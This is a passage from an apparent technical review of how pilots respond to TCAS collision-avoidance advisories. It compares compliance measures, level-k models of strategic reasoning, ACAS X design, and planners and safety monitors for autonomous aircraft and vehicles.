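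For the same 148 climb advisories, the share of responses counted as opposite is 18% under Method A and 3% under Method B. The share of pilots counted as following the advisory changes much less, from 22% to 30%, so most pilots did not follow it under either method. Some of the 24% counted as opposite in the Boston data may also have been pilots who were still slowing a descent.

In the United States, Londner and Moss applied a looser definition to 80,955 encounters that 20 radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft was moving in the advised direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds. By that measure, 56% complied. An aircraft already climbing at 400 feet per minute when TCAS issued a climb advisory would meet this definition even if its pilot did not respond.

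Pilots' own accounts suggest far better compliance. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) surveyed 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories.

| Data | Advisories | What counted as following | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2005–2006 | climb | starting within 5 seconds and reaching 1,500 feet per minute | 13% |
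| Europe, Method A | climb | more than 1,200 feet per minute after 8 seconds | 22% |
| Europe, Method B | the same climbs | roughly what a standard pilot could have reached after 8 seconds | 30% |
| US radars, 2008–2016 | climb and descend | 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Pilot survey, 2017 | all kinds | the pilot's own account | about 89% |

These figures come from different places and years, so the definition doesn't explain every difference between them. But a modeller who fits a model to "the compliance rate" has to choose one of them, and simulated pilots who match the first row will behave very differently from those who match the fourth. The modeller should score the simulated flights by the same definition as the real ones. Method B seems the best available, because it separates a late or gentle response from a wrong one. IATA, the airlines'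 trade association, planned to add measures based on Method B to its airline safety dashboard in 2025. Data recorded on board could show the timing of a response more precisely than a radar that updates every 4 or 5 seconds.

### What pilots can see

Many of the pilots who didn't comply could probably see the other aircraft. In good weather, US controllers often let pilots keep their own distance from aircraft they can see, which is called visual separation. TCAS has no information about whether visual separation is in use, so it may issue an advisory when two aircraft are passing each other safely. Kuchar and Drumm think this partly explains why advisories were about ten times as frequent around Boston as around European airports. Many of the Boston advisories came as aircraft approached the airport's parallel runways.

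US rules allow a crew to disregard an advisory when it has definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear. A climb can also be disruptive for a crew about to land, because it has to abandon the landing. Londner and Moss found that 45% of pilots complied on parallel approaches, compared with 62% elsewhere. When an advisory on a parallel approach would have reversed the aircraft's vertical direction, only 7% complied.

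The survey results are consistent with this. Of the pilots who gave a reason for not following an advisory, 45% said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight. Another 15% said the advisory had ended before they could respond, 11% mentioned being close to the ground, and about 4% said they had received a contradictory instruction from a controller. Of the advisories that pilots did not follow, 46% came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they did follow.

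Eyesight doesn't fully explain why pilots depart from advisories. Above 29,000 feet, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft, pilots gave the required response to only 4 of 28 climb advisories, as judged by Method A, and responded too weakly to 20. This contradicts a common belief, noted by Michalski and Drozdowski, that pilots disregard advisories mainly at low altitude. Opposite responses did become rarer with height, falling from 6 of 11 below 3,000 feet to 2 of 28 above 29,000. Visual judgement could explain that pattern, but so could the fact that more aircraft are descending near the ground, since Method A counts an aircraft that is still descending as going the wrong way.

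Slow reactions can't be the whole explanation either. In 78% of the climb advisories still active after 12 seconds, the pilot was responding the same way as after 8 seconds. Most pilots who had begun climbing weakly were still doing so, and most who had done nothing had still not responded.

A crew that declines an advisory because it can see the traffic may be safe. But among aircraft that passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance was associated with greater separation. After descend advisories, the average vertical distance was 407 feet when pilots complied, 295 feet when they responded too weakly, and 60 feet when they went the wrong way. These averages come from only four, twelve and two cases, respectively.

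### Several explanations for the same figures

All of the radar data contradict the assumption that pilots always respond as TCAS expects. That gave Lee and Wolpert a good reason to build a different model, but rejecting the assumption does not establish what should replace it.

The Boston figures are easy to reproduce without assuming that pilots reason strategically, or even that they have goals or any beliefs about the other crew. If pilots' vertical speeds after a climb advisory vary at random, following a normal distribution with a mean of 580 feet per minute and a standard deviation of 820, then 13% of pilots reach 1,500 feet per minute, 63% climb more slowly, and 24% descend. This calculation leaves out the 5-second limit.

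The fit is exact because a normal distribution has two adjustable parameters, and three percentages that add up to 100 contain only two independent numbers. Lee and Wolpert's model has more parameters, including three utility weights, a level and the number of options each pilot considers. A modeller who adjusted these until the model gave 13%, 63% and 24% would learn almost nothing about whether pilots reason in levels.

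Distraction and visual judgement could produce the same percentages. A busy crew may react late, and a crew watching the other aircraft may make a smaller correction than the TCAS advisory required. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply, and say this needs separate research.

Their more detailed results are just as ambiguous. By Method B, 15 of the 22 pilots who were flying level when TCAS told them to climb made no clear response. They might have been level-0 pilots who held course out of habit, or level-2 pilots who expected the other crew to move. They might equally have been busy with something else, or have seen that the aircraft would miss each other. In all four cases, the radar would show an aircraft in level flight.

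In one incident in the EUROCONTROL study, the crew did reason about the other aircraft. They took no action on a "descend" advisory because the traffic was below them and climbing, and they believed descending towards it would increase the risk. This resembles a level-1 pilot's response to an aircraft that carries on as before. But the crew could have reached the same conclusion by extending the other aircraft's path on a display, without considering what its pilot might decide.

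To isolate strategic reasoning, an experimenter would have to keep the geometry, the advisory and the view from the cockpit the same, and change only what the pilot believes about the other crew. For example, the experimenter could tell half the crews in a simulator that the other aircraft is unmanned and will hold its course, and tell the rest that its pilots have received the opposite advisory. Pilots who only make random errors would respond the same way in both groups. In the earlier example with a collision weight of 35, a level-1 pilot would climb at 25 feet per second in the first group and 10 in the second.

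Such an experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 40% of crews in one group complied fully and 55% in the other, about 170 independent encounters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Existing experiments could also test new predictions. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, reported that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference to compliance, but a training programme improved it. A modeller could fit a level-k model to the runs with the original display and training, then check whether it predicts the results for the changed display and the new training. The display test would be particularly informative, because some of the level-k simulations described earlier suggest that what pilots can observe has a large effect on safety.

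### A model without strategic reasoning

A level-k model of pilots already has a serious rival. Londner and Moss built a network that predicts whether a pilot will comply from five facts about the encounter:

- whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's current vertical direction
- whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory is to climb or to descend
- how far apart the aircraft are horizontally
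- how fast the aircraft is already climbing or descending

The network's predictions differ sharply between encounters, even though it contains no goals, levels or beliefs. Away from parallel runways, the predicted chance of compliance ranges from 19% to more than 99%.

A level-k model should have to beat predictions based on the first of these facts alone. Pilots complied with 29% of the advisories that reversed their direction, which implies that they complied with about 71% of the rest. Predicting that pilots comply except when an advisory reverses their direction would therefore be right about 71% of the time, compared with 56% for always predicting compliance.

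Some of that accuracy comes from the loose definition of compliance, under which an aircraft already climbing can comply with a climb advisory by doing nothing. A level-k model scored on the same data would have the same advantage. The modeled pilots also dislike changing course, so the model should predict less compliance with reversals, as the network does. If that prediction were correct, the reason might be the effort term in the model's utility function rather than its account of how pilots reason about each other. A fair comparison would therefore include a version of the level-k model with the same goals but no beliefs about the other pilot's decisions.

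Londner and Moss also show why differences between encounters matter to a planner, whatever their cause. They simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters under two assumptions. Under the first, every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory had a 66% chance of responding. Under the second, the chance had the same average but varied between encounters as the network predicts. The estimated risk of an NMAC was higher under the second assumption, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response mattered most. A level-k model that reproduced only the average compliance rate could understate the risk in the same way.

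The network predicts whether a pilot complies, but not how quickly or how strongly, and it covers only encounters that begin with a climb or descend advisory. It also cannot predict what would happen if designers changed what the other aircraft does. Level-k could be worth its extra assumptions for predicting the effects of such changes, if an experiment like the one above showed that pilots' beliefs matter.

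### Five encounters from a radar-based model

The most direct published comparison between a level-k pilot model and flight data is in Musavi and colleagues' 2017 study. They had no records of encounters with unmanned aircraft, so they compared the level-k model with another model, Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, which uses statistics from real radar recordings to generate new pairs of flight paths with similar properties.

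Musavi and colleagues selected encounters 3, 16, 23, 34 and 45 from the laboratory's published samples. They started their own simulated aircraft with the same positions, headings and speeds, and compared the resulting paths. In encounter 3, the aircraft were closest after about 40 seconds in the Lincoln model and 42 seconds in the level-k model, and the two minimum distances differed by about 0.05 nautical miles. Musavi and colleagues report that the other four encounters gave similar results, and that the two models always matched on whether the aircraft lost separation.

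A difference of 0.05 nautical miles is about 300 feet. That is only 1% of the 5 nautical miles of separation that the study was concerned with, but 60% of the 500-foot horizontal limit for an NMAC. A match this close may be good enough for a study of traffic flow but too rough for a study of collisions.

Musavi and colleagues chose the five encounters in which neither aircraft changed altitude or speed to resolve the conflict, because their simulated pilots could only turn. This was a sensible way to find comparable cases, but it excludes every maneuver that TCAS advises. The comparison provides no evidence about how pilots respond to an advisory or how the model performs on encounters in general.

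Musavi and colleagues also had to choose the pilots' levels. In encounter 3, they made one pilot level 1 and the other level 0, without giving a reason. Each pilot could have any of three levels, so there were nine possible pairings. If each pairing had an independent 20% chance of resembling a given pair of flight paths, at least one would do so 87% of the time. The real chances are neither known nor independent, so this figure only illustrates why the choice of levels matters. The match would be much stronger evidence if they had fixed the levels before looking at the paths, or reported the results for all nine pairings.

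The comparison also lacks a simpler model. A level-0 pilot in this study flies straight on, so one of the two modeled pilots in encounter 3 doesn't reason about the other aircraft. It would be useful to know how closely a model in which both aircraft fly straight, or both simply turn away from nearby traffic, would match the same paths.

This evidence therefore goes only as far as the second of the four tests, and only for a handful of selected cases. Musavi and colleagues acknowledge that the validation will not be complete until someone has collected real data on airspace shared with unmanned aircraft and carefully compared them with the model. They also see it as a strength that the model has many adjustable weights and that designers can add or remove goals until it agrees with the data. That flexibility would help designers build a useful model, but it also makes agreement easier to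 get, so they would need a second set of encounters to test the adjusted version.

### What driving data can add

Road traffic provides much better data for such tests. Drivers constantly merge, overtake and cross each other's paths, and a camera above a junction or motorway can record what both drivers do in thousands of these interactions. A modeller can fit a model to some of them and test it on the rest.

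Tian and colleagues did this in the merging study described earlier, which meets the third test on a small scale. It doesn't meet the fourth, because they compared only versions in which drivers reason about each other. A rule based only on the two cars' distances and speeds might have predicted equally well who would yield.

Albaba and Yildiz, whose aircraft models appear above, tested level-k models of drivers in *Driver Modeling Through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020). They compared the trained policies with recordings of real drivers on two American highways, using a statistical test to check whether each driver's actions differed detectably from the model's. This is stricter than comparing averages, because errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

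However, this kind of test passes a model unless the data clearly contradict it, so a poor model can easily pass when there are few observations. Suppose a model predicts that a driver in a certain situation will keep the same speed 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. With five observations, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the error about 81% of the time. With 50, it would almost always find it. Users therefore need to know how many observations each match is based on, and how often a deliberately poor model would have passed.

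Another objection is that many driving models assume a level-0 driver treats other cars as fixed obstacles. Hardly anyone drives like that, and the error carries over to every higher level.

In *Generalized Dynamic Cognitive Hierarchy Models for Strategic Driving Behavior* (2022), Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki model level-0 drivers as following simple rules that let them switch between giving way and going ahead as the situation develops. Using two large collections of recorded traffic, they found that such rules suit level-0 behaviour well. Higher-level drivers in the model may settle for a manoeuvre that is safe enough instead of finding the best one.

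Level 0 alone could also explain how people drive, without the higher levels, if a level-0 driver is one who reacts to other cars without considering what their drivers will decide. In the laboratory games, a better account of level 0 greatly increased the share of people the model classified as level 0. If the same happens on the road, much of what looks like strategic driving could be well-practised reactions. A study could check this by comparing the full model with its level-0 rules alone on new interactions, and reporting how much the higher levels improve the predictions.

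Results from roads would still not settle the question for aircraft. Unlike drivers, pilots seldom experience a close encounter, can't stop, and may know where the other aircraft is only from a symbol on a display.

### When a crew has not seen the other aircraft

Level-k assumes that each player knows there is a game. A pilot who hasn't noticed the other aircraft can't form a belief about what its crew will do, and so can't choose a best response to it.

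One of the incidents in the EUROCONTROL study shows how this can happen. A BAe 125 business jet and a small Cessna 152 were flying towards each other near an airport, and both began to descend. At 1,700 feet, the jet's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb. They could see the Cessna but didn't realise that it was descending too, and they continued their descent to land. Thirteen seconds later the instruction changed to "descend", and soon afterwards the aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. The Cessna's pilot didn't see the jet until the last moment.

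The Cessna's pilot was not responding to the jet, but from the flight paths alone, a modeller might classify the pilot as level 0, for flying on regardless, or as level 2, for leaving the manoeuvre to the jet. The jet's crew knew about the Cessna but misjudged its path. Following the first advisory would have given them more than 250 feet of vertical separation.

A worse case occurred near Washington on 29 January 2025, when a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided at night over the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard died. According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the jet in sight and had received permission to keep visual separation from it. The jet's crew heard "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds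 before the collision. TCAS did not then advise them to climb or descend, because the aircraft were only about 300 feet up and it does not issue such advisories so close to the ground. The jet's nose began to rise only about a second before the impact.

This last movement suggests that the jet's crew did not see the helicopter, or did not recognise the danger, until it was too late. Until then they were flying a normal approach. They knew from the traffic alert that another aircraft was near, but a level-k pilot needs to know much more than that to predict what the other crew will do. The helicopter's crew reported seeing the jet, but a crew can make that report in good faith while looking at another aircraft's lights. If that happened here, they may have responded sensibly to the wrong aircraft.

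The accident doesn't refute level-k as a description of crews who are aware of each other. It does show that a model of encounters needs an earlier step, in which each pilot may or may not notice the other aircraft. If d is the probability of noticing it in time, the chance that a pilot takes action a is

P(a) = d × [chance of a for a pilot who has noticed] + (1 − d) × [chance of a in routine flying]

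Level-k reasoning applies only to the first part. Lee and Wolpert's simulated pilots always see the other aircraft. Lee and Wolpert acknowledge that a proper model should limit how far and in which directions pilots can see, and allow for pilots who miss an aircraft because they are busy.

Leaving out this step can distort the estimated level mix. Suppose that 30% of pilots fail to notice the other aircraft, and that 10% of the rest are level-0 pilots who hold course. Both groups fly identically, so a modeller who assumes that everyone has noticed will conclude that 37% of pilots are at level 0. If a better display then halved the share who failed to notice, only 23.5% of pilots would fly straight on for either reason, but a model with a fixed level mix would still predict 37%.

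To separate the two groups, researchers need to know where pilots were looking or what they knew at the time. In a simulator, researchers could track the pilots' eyes or pause the exercise to ask the crew where the traffic is. After real incidents, cockpit recordings and interviews can help. In the EUROCONTROL case, information about what the Cessna's pilot had seen, rather than the radar track, ruled out a strategic explanation.

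## Planning around a person who is modelled this way

A designer often has to choose an advisory rule, or a manoeuvre for an autonomous aircraft, before anyone knows whether pilots reason in levels. The designer then needs a way to turn an uncertain prediction into an action, and a fallback for encounters where the prediction fails. Researchers have tested several methods for this, almost entirely in simulation, and no person interacted with the finished system in any of the tests described here.

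### The planning formula

Suppose an automated aircraft can take action a, and the pilot of the other aircraft may take action b. The expected utility of a is

EU(a) = sum over levels k of P(k) × [sum over actions b of π_k(b|m) × U(a, b)]

P(k) is the belief that the pilot reasons at level k, and π_k(b|m) is that level's policy, as in the formula for updating beliefs. U(a, b) is the utility of the outcome when the aircraft takes action a and the pilot takes action b. The aircraft takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is a best response to the population of pilots, weighted by how likely each level is.

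U should be the designer's utility, not the pilot's. A modelled pilot may accept a smaller separation to save effort, and a designer who copied the pilot's utility weights would build the same compromise into the aircraft.

Choosing an advisory rule takes more work, because the designer controls only the advice and the two pilots choose the manoeuvres. New advice also changes what each pilot expects of the other. The designer therefore has to recompute every level's policy under each candidate rule, or the simulated pilots would respond to the new advice as if the rule had not changed. The next step is to simulate encounters between pilots drawn from the level mix and compare the numbers of NMACs and alerts. Lee and Wolpert's trial of horizontal advisories was a small version of this search.

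Li and colleagues apply the formula to a sequence of actions. Their simulated self-driving car looks three one-second steps ahead and maximises

[sum over steps t of γ^t × expected reward at step t]

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The plan must also have at least a 99% chance of keeping the two cars a safe distance apart at all three steps. This condition stops a quick journey from making up for a high risk of collision, which could happen if both were terms in one sum. However, the program calculates the 99% from its model of the other driver, so the true chance may be much lower.

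### One encounter, four plans

Suppose an automated aircraft replaces one pilot in the climb-or-descend game. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for the fuel used in climbing. In the earlier mix of levels, the human descends with probability 0.65. If the automated aircraft climbs, it collides 35% of the time, and its average penalty is 36, including the fuel. If it descends, its average penalty is 65, so climbing is clearly better.

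If the estimate was wrong and only 35% of pilots descend, climbing has an expected loss of 66 and descending 35, so the aircraft has picked the worse option. The two options are equally good when p, the probability that the human descends, is 0.505, as in the two-pilot game. If a collision cost a million instead of 100, this break-even point would be 0.5000005. The designer therefore doesn't need to know exactly how bad a collision is, only whether the pilot is more likely to climb or descend. But even the right choice leaves an unacceptable collision rate of 35%.

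The designer could use the model in four ways.

If the aircraft's plan treats every pilot as level 1, it predicts that the pilot will descend, so the aircraft climbs, with a predicted loss of only 1. With the real mix of pilots, the expected loss is 36. Planning this way would also rule out any precaution with a loss greater than 1, because the model includes no risk for the precaution to reduce.

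When the plan allows for a mix, the aircraft still climbs, but the calculation now includes the 35% risk. That risk matters if the aircraft has another option, such as an early detour that carries a penalty of 10 and avoids the pilot whatever the pilot does. The detour is best unless p is above 0.91 or below 0.10, so a model that predicts pilots' choices only moderately well would almost never justify skipping it.

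**The aircraft can update its belief during the encounter.** Suppose the pilot's first movement matches their final direction 90% of the time. An aircraft that waits for that movement and then goes the opposite way collides in 10% of encounters and loses 10.6 on average. The gain depends on having time to wait, and a pilot may take five seconds to begin a manoeuvre.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, the car updated its estimate of the other driver's level, going first through an intersection when the driver was level 1 and giving way when the driver was level 2. The simulated drivers followed the same two models that the car was choosing between, so one of the models was always right, but a real driver might fit neither.

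The aircraft could **plan for the worst case** by choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Here that means descending, because the loss from a collision is then 100 instead of 101, but that difference is a poor reason to choose a direction. Tossing a coin would limit the average loss to 50.5 whatever the pilot does. Li and colleagues reject worst-case planning as too cautious because it treats the other driver as an opponent trying to do harm. Worst-case planning makes more sense as a fallback, if the aircraft has an option like the detour.

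### Moving early and agreeing on a rule

These plans rely on a guess about the pilot's choice, but the pilot can also react to the automated aircraft. Suppose that aircraft starts climbing early, and 80% of pilots notice and descend. The other 20% choose as they would have anyway. If 65% of that group descend, the collision rate is 7% and the average loss is 8. If only 35% of them descend, the average loss is 14.

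By comparison, an aircraft programmed with the exact value of p but giving no signal would still lose 35 or 36. Even when p is 0.35 and climbing is the wrong guess, an early climb does better than a descent chosen using the exact value of p if at least 48% of pilots respond to the climb. Making the manoeuvre easy to see could therefore be a better use of money than estimating the level mix.

A climb can serve as a signal only if the other pilot notices it. A standard climb moves an aircraft only about 85 feet in its first five seconds, which a pilot several miles away is unlikely to notice by eye. The signal may have to reach that pilot through a cockpit display or over a data link.

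An agreed rule can achieve the same thing without waiting for anyone to notice. If all pilots know that the automated aircraft always climbs, and 90% of them descend as the rule requires, the average loss is 11. The table compares the plans. The chances of noticing, judging correctly and complying are invented.

| Plan | Average loss if 65% of pilots would descend | Average loss if 35% would |
|---|---|---|
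| Climb | 36 | 66 |
| Descend | 65 | 35 |
| Toss a coin | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Watch the first movement, then do the opposite | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Make an early detour | 10 | 10 |
| Climb early and visibly | 8 | 14 |
| Always climb, under a rule that pilots know | 11 | 11 |

The last four plans also depend far less on the estimate of p. Pilots can also learn a rule from experience, which would be difficult if the aircraft changed direction whenever a new estimate of p crossed 0.505.

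TCAS units already coordinate by such a rule, and ACAS X keeps it. One unit chooses a direction first and sends a message that limits the other's choice. Katz and colleagues note that jointly optimising the two systems' manoeuvres would be better in theory, but that it needs more communication and works poorly when their measurements are uncertain.

The rule is less obvious for turns. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to their own right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When paths cross at an angle, the best combination of turns is less clear. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, therefore uses a separate table to choose which message to send.

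Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond. Some of the further reduction comes from having two aircraft move. But the rule coordinates only the TCAS units, and the crews still have to follow the advisories.

### Designing advice for unreliable pilots

A warning system can allow for unpredictable pilots without a theory of how they reason. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer treated advice as a sequence of decisions with uncertain results. Their program covers every combination of relative height, vertical speeds, current advisory and pilot response on a grid of about 472,000 states. Using dynamic programming, it starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards one second at a time, calculating which advisory has the lowest expected cost from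 each state.

The system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 0.01 to a first alert, 0.009 to strengthening the advice and 0.01 to reversing it. Leaving aside later changes to the advice, an alert is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. In one example encounter, the expected penalty was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for staying silent and 0.055 for advising a climb, so the system advised a descent.

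As described earlier, simulated pilots have a one-in-six chance each second of responding to a first advisory. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models of how pilots respond when the advice changes. In the simple model, the pilot follows the new advice with probability 1/4 and otherwise ignores all advice. In the model with memory, a pilot who doesn't switch keeps following the old advice. That makes a wrong first advisory more dangerous, so the system reverses its advice in more situations to give the pilot more time to change direction.

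The real system can't directly measure whether a pilot is responding, so it infers this from the aircraft's vertical speed using Bayes' rule, much as a planner would infer a person's level.

The table gives NMACs per 100,000 simulated encounters for each combination of system and pilot:

| System | Simple random pilots | Random pilots with memory | Pilots with a fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for simple random pilots | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
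| Designed for random pilots with memory | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Designed for pilots with a fixed delay | 14.0 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| TCAS | 26.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |

Designing for unreliable pilots did almost no harm when the pilots were reliable. With fixed-delay pilots, the system designed for simple random pilots had 5.9 NMACs and the system designed for fixed-delay pilots had 5.8, a difference well within the estimates' typical error of about 10%. The reverse mistake, described earlier, did far more harm. The systems designed for random pilots also issued an alert in only 13% of encounters, compared with 47.5% for TCAS. A designer who is unsure how reliable pilots are should therefore assume some randomness.

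These simulated pilots never think about the other crew. The other aircraft has no warning system and changes speed and direction at random, so the advice has the form of a level-1 choice. If compliance depends on what pilots expect the other crew to do, this method will miss that effect. In principle, a designer could replace the one-in-six chance with probabilities from a level-k policy, but every added detail makes the table larger. Just giving the pilot a memory raised the number of states to 1.75 million and the computing time from 2.5 to 11.5 minutes.

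#### How ACAS X treats the pilot

ACAS X grew out of this work. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue that TCAS is fragile because it predicts a single future in which pilots behave as assumed. They say the Überlingen collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was not complying and told the Boeing to climb instead.

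Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X still models a pilot's delay as random, with the same chance of responding each second. If that chance is one in six, about 16% of pilots will not have responded after ten seconds, but nearly all will eventually. Under this model, about half of the pilots who had done nothing after 8 seconds would start to respond within the next four. In the European radar data that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, most such pilots had still not responded by then, although radar might not show a response that had only just begun. A model in which some pilots never respond may be more accurate.

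When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, and a collision is still some way off, ACAS X tends to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Waiting is sensible if the other aircraft moves at random, but it wastes a chance to signal if the other pilot would see an early climb and respond. A planner that leaves out the other pilot's reactions could therefore undervalue moving early, and a level-k model with several decisions could help estimate by how much.

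The largest comparison with TCAS in these sources is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which tests ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. It simulated close encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours in Europe. ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS did better in encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

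EUROCONTROL simulated two kinds of pilot, one who gives the standard response and one who never responds. In the radar data, pilots most often moved the right way but too slowly or gently, which falls between the two. *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking as part of a European programme to modernise air traffic management, describes a "typical" pilot model that includes a wider range of the responses seen in practice. Testing with that model, and then with level-k pilots, would show whether the advantage depends on how the pilots behave.

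Another option is for the aircraft to carry out advisories automatically. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* examines this option because pilots often don't respond exactly as TCAS expects. Automation would remove one crew's delay, but a pilot might still be flying the other aircraft by hand.

A European Union rule (2025) already allows large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry the new system, ACAS Xa, in place of TCAS version 7.1. In the United States, FlightGlobal reported a year after the Potomac collision that a bill pressing the FAA to plan for widespread adoption had still not become law.

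### When every aircraft runs agreed software

The case for equilibrium is stronger when no human makes the decisions. *Game-theoretic Resolution of Stochastic Multi-aircraft Near Midair Collisions* (Wang and Li, 2025) models several small unmanned aircraft in conflict as a congestion game, in which an option becomes less attractive as more players use it. Each aircraft has its own objective, and together they follow a Nash equilibrium.

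Wang and Li also replace the yes-or-no definition of an NMAC with measures based on probability. They use the probability that each aircraft is in each possible state over time, which lets a designer calculate the risk that two aircraft come too close even if neither path is certain. They numerically simulate one representative encounter to analyse how safe and efficient the equilibrium paths are under several NMAC thresholds.

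If one organisation supplies the software for every aircraft, it can install the same equilibrium in all of them, with a rule for choosing one if there are several. It then doesn't have to predict what the other aircraft will do. In the climb-or-descend game, this would reduce the combined loss to 1, because one aircraft would climb and the other would descend.

Equilibrium is much less useful when one of the aircraft has a human pilot. The pilot may not know which equilibrium the software has selected, and the designer of the unmanned aircraft can't assume that the pilot will work it out. Teaching pilots the rule could solve this, but the designer would then be relying on pilots to follow the rule rather than to find an equilibrium themselves.

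### Planners that use levels

Recent research has used level-k to control machines as well as to predict people. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, presented a level-k planner for vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Eight vehicles with 15 possible actions each have about 2.5 billion joint actions at every step, far too many to check.

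At level 0, each vehicle computes a cautious path by assuming that the others keep their current speed and direction. The planner then assigns vehicles to level 1 or level 2 according to how complicated their surroundings are. Each vehicle plans around nearby lower-level vehicles using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and focuses mostly on the promising ones. The search discards unsafe actions before evaluating them.

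Lin and colleagues compared it with ordinary tree search and with planners based on a Nash equilibrium and on a leader-follower game:

| | Four vehicles turning left | Eight vehicles, turning or going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, level-k planner | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions, ordinary tree search | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Collisions, Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 35.2% |
| Collisions, leader-follower | 18.2% | 47.8% |
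| Near-collisions, level-k planner | 1.7% | 3.6% |

The "collision-free" result comes from simulations of two kinds of intersection, where every vehicle used the same planner and could observe the position of every other vehicle. No humans took part, and Lin and colleagues leave traffic that mixes people and robots to future work. They report ten trials for the four-vehicle case, and ten runs without a collision are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of up to 26% per run. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the levels from that of discarding unsafe actions, which could prevent many collisions by itself.

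The program assigns each automated vehicle its level, so a level-2 vehicle can rely on level-1 behaviour from a neighbour assigned that level. The hierarchy therefore works like an agreed order of priority. No program assigns levels to people, so results from automated vehicles alone are weak evidence of how well the planner would handle a human driver.

*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) uses level-k reasoning to model a chase in which one simulated vehicle tries to catch another before it reaches a safe area, while random winds push both off course. Level-0 vehicles move at random. Each vehicle has a maximum reasoning level and estimates its opponent's level from the path so far. In one version both levels stay fixed, and in another a vehicle adjusts its own level to its estimate of the opponent's.

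Again, both sides are computer models. The results also wouldn't transfer directly to aircraft encounters, because a chase has a winner and a loser. An evader who reveals its next turn helps the pursuer, whereas two aircraft both benefit when one makes its intentions obvious. A planner developed for chases may therefore learn to hide information that a pilot needs.

### Growing cautious when the model fails

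A planner that updates its belief about a pilot's level can become more confident just as its model is failing. Suppose the pilot does something that has a 2% chance under level 1 and a 0.1% chance under level 2. If the two levels were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives level 1 a probability of 95%. This probability is high even though neither level predicted the action well, because the calculation only compares the two levels with each other.

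Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, address this for self-driving cars. They use a leader-follower game instead of level-k, but a designer could apply the same idea to levels. Their car has an ordinary planner and a separate safety monitor that takes over when a collision is close to becoming unavoidable. The monitor works as follows:

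1. Calculate how likely each possible movement of the human driver is, if the driver is a leader or a follower and chooses with high, medium or low precision. This precision has the same role as lambda in quantal response.
2. Watch what the driver does, and update the probability of each combination of role and precision.
3. Ignore future movements whose overall probability is below a small threshold.
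4. Find every situation in which the remaining movements could cause a collision within two seconds despite the car's best efforts, and take over at the edge of that region.

When the driver behaves as the game predicts, high precision becomes more probable, so the monitor can ignore many movements and the car can proceed more freely. Surprising behaviour in either role makes low precision more probable. At low precision all movements are almost equally likely, so the monitor ignores none of them and returns to worst-case protection.

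A single unexpected action can change the aircraft's best choice. In the climb-or-descend game, suppose there is a 95% probability that the aircraft's model fits the pilot. The model predicts a descent with probability 0.95, while a pilot who doesn't fit it descends half the time. Climbing has an expected loss of about 8, less than the 10 for the detour. If the pilot then takes an action that has a 5% chance under the model and a 50% chance otherwise, the probability that the model fits falls to 66%. The expected loss from climbing rises to about 22, so the detour becomes the better choice.

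Tian and colleagues tested the monitor with three kinds of simulated driver, in 20 interactions each at a roundabout and on a highway. The table gives the average number of time steps for which the monitor was in control:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, always worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, always worst case | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
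| Plays it with more errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the other car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred in any of these tests, but each test had only 20 interactions, so a true collision rate of up to 14% could still have produced none.

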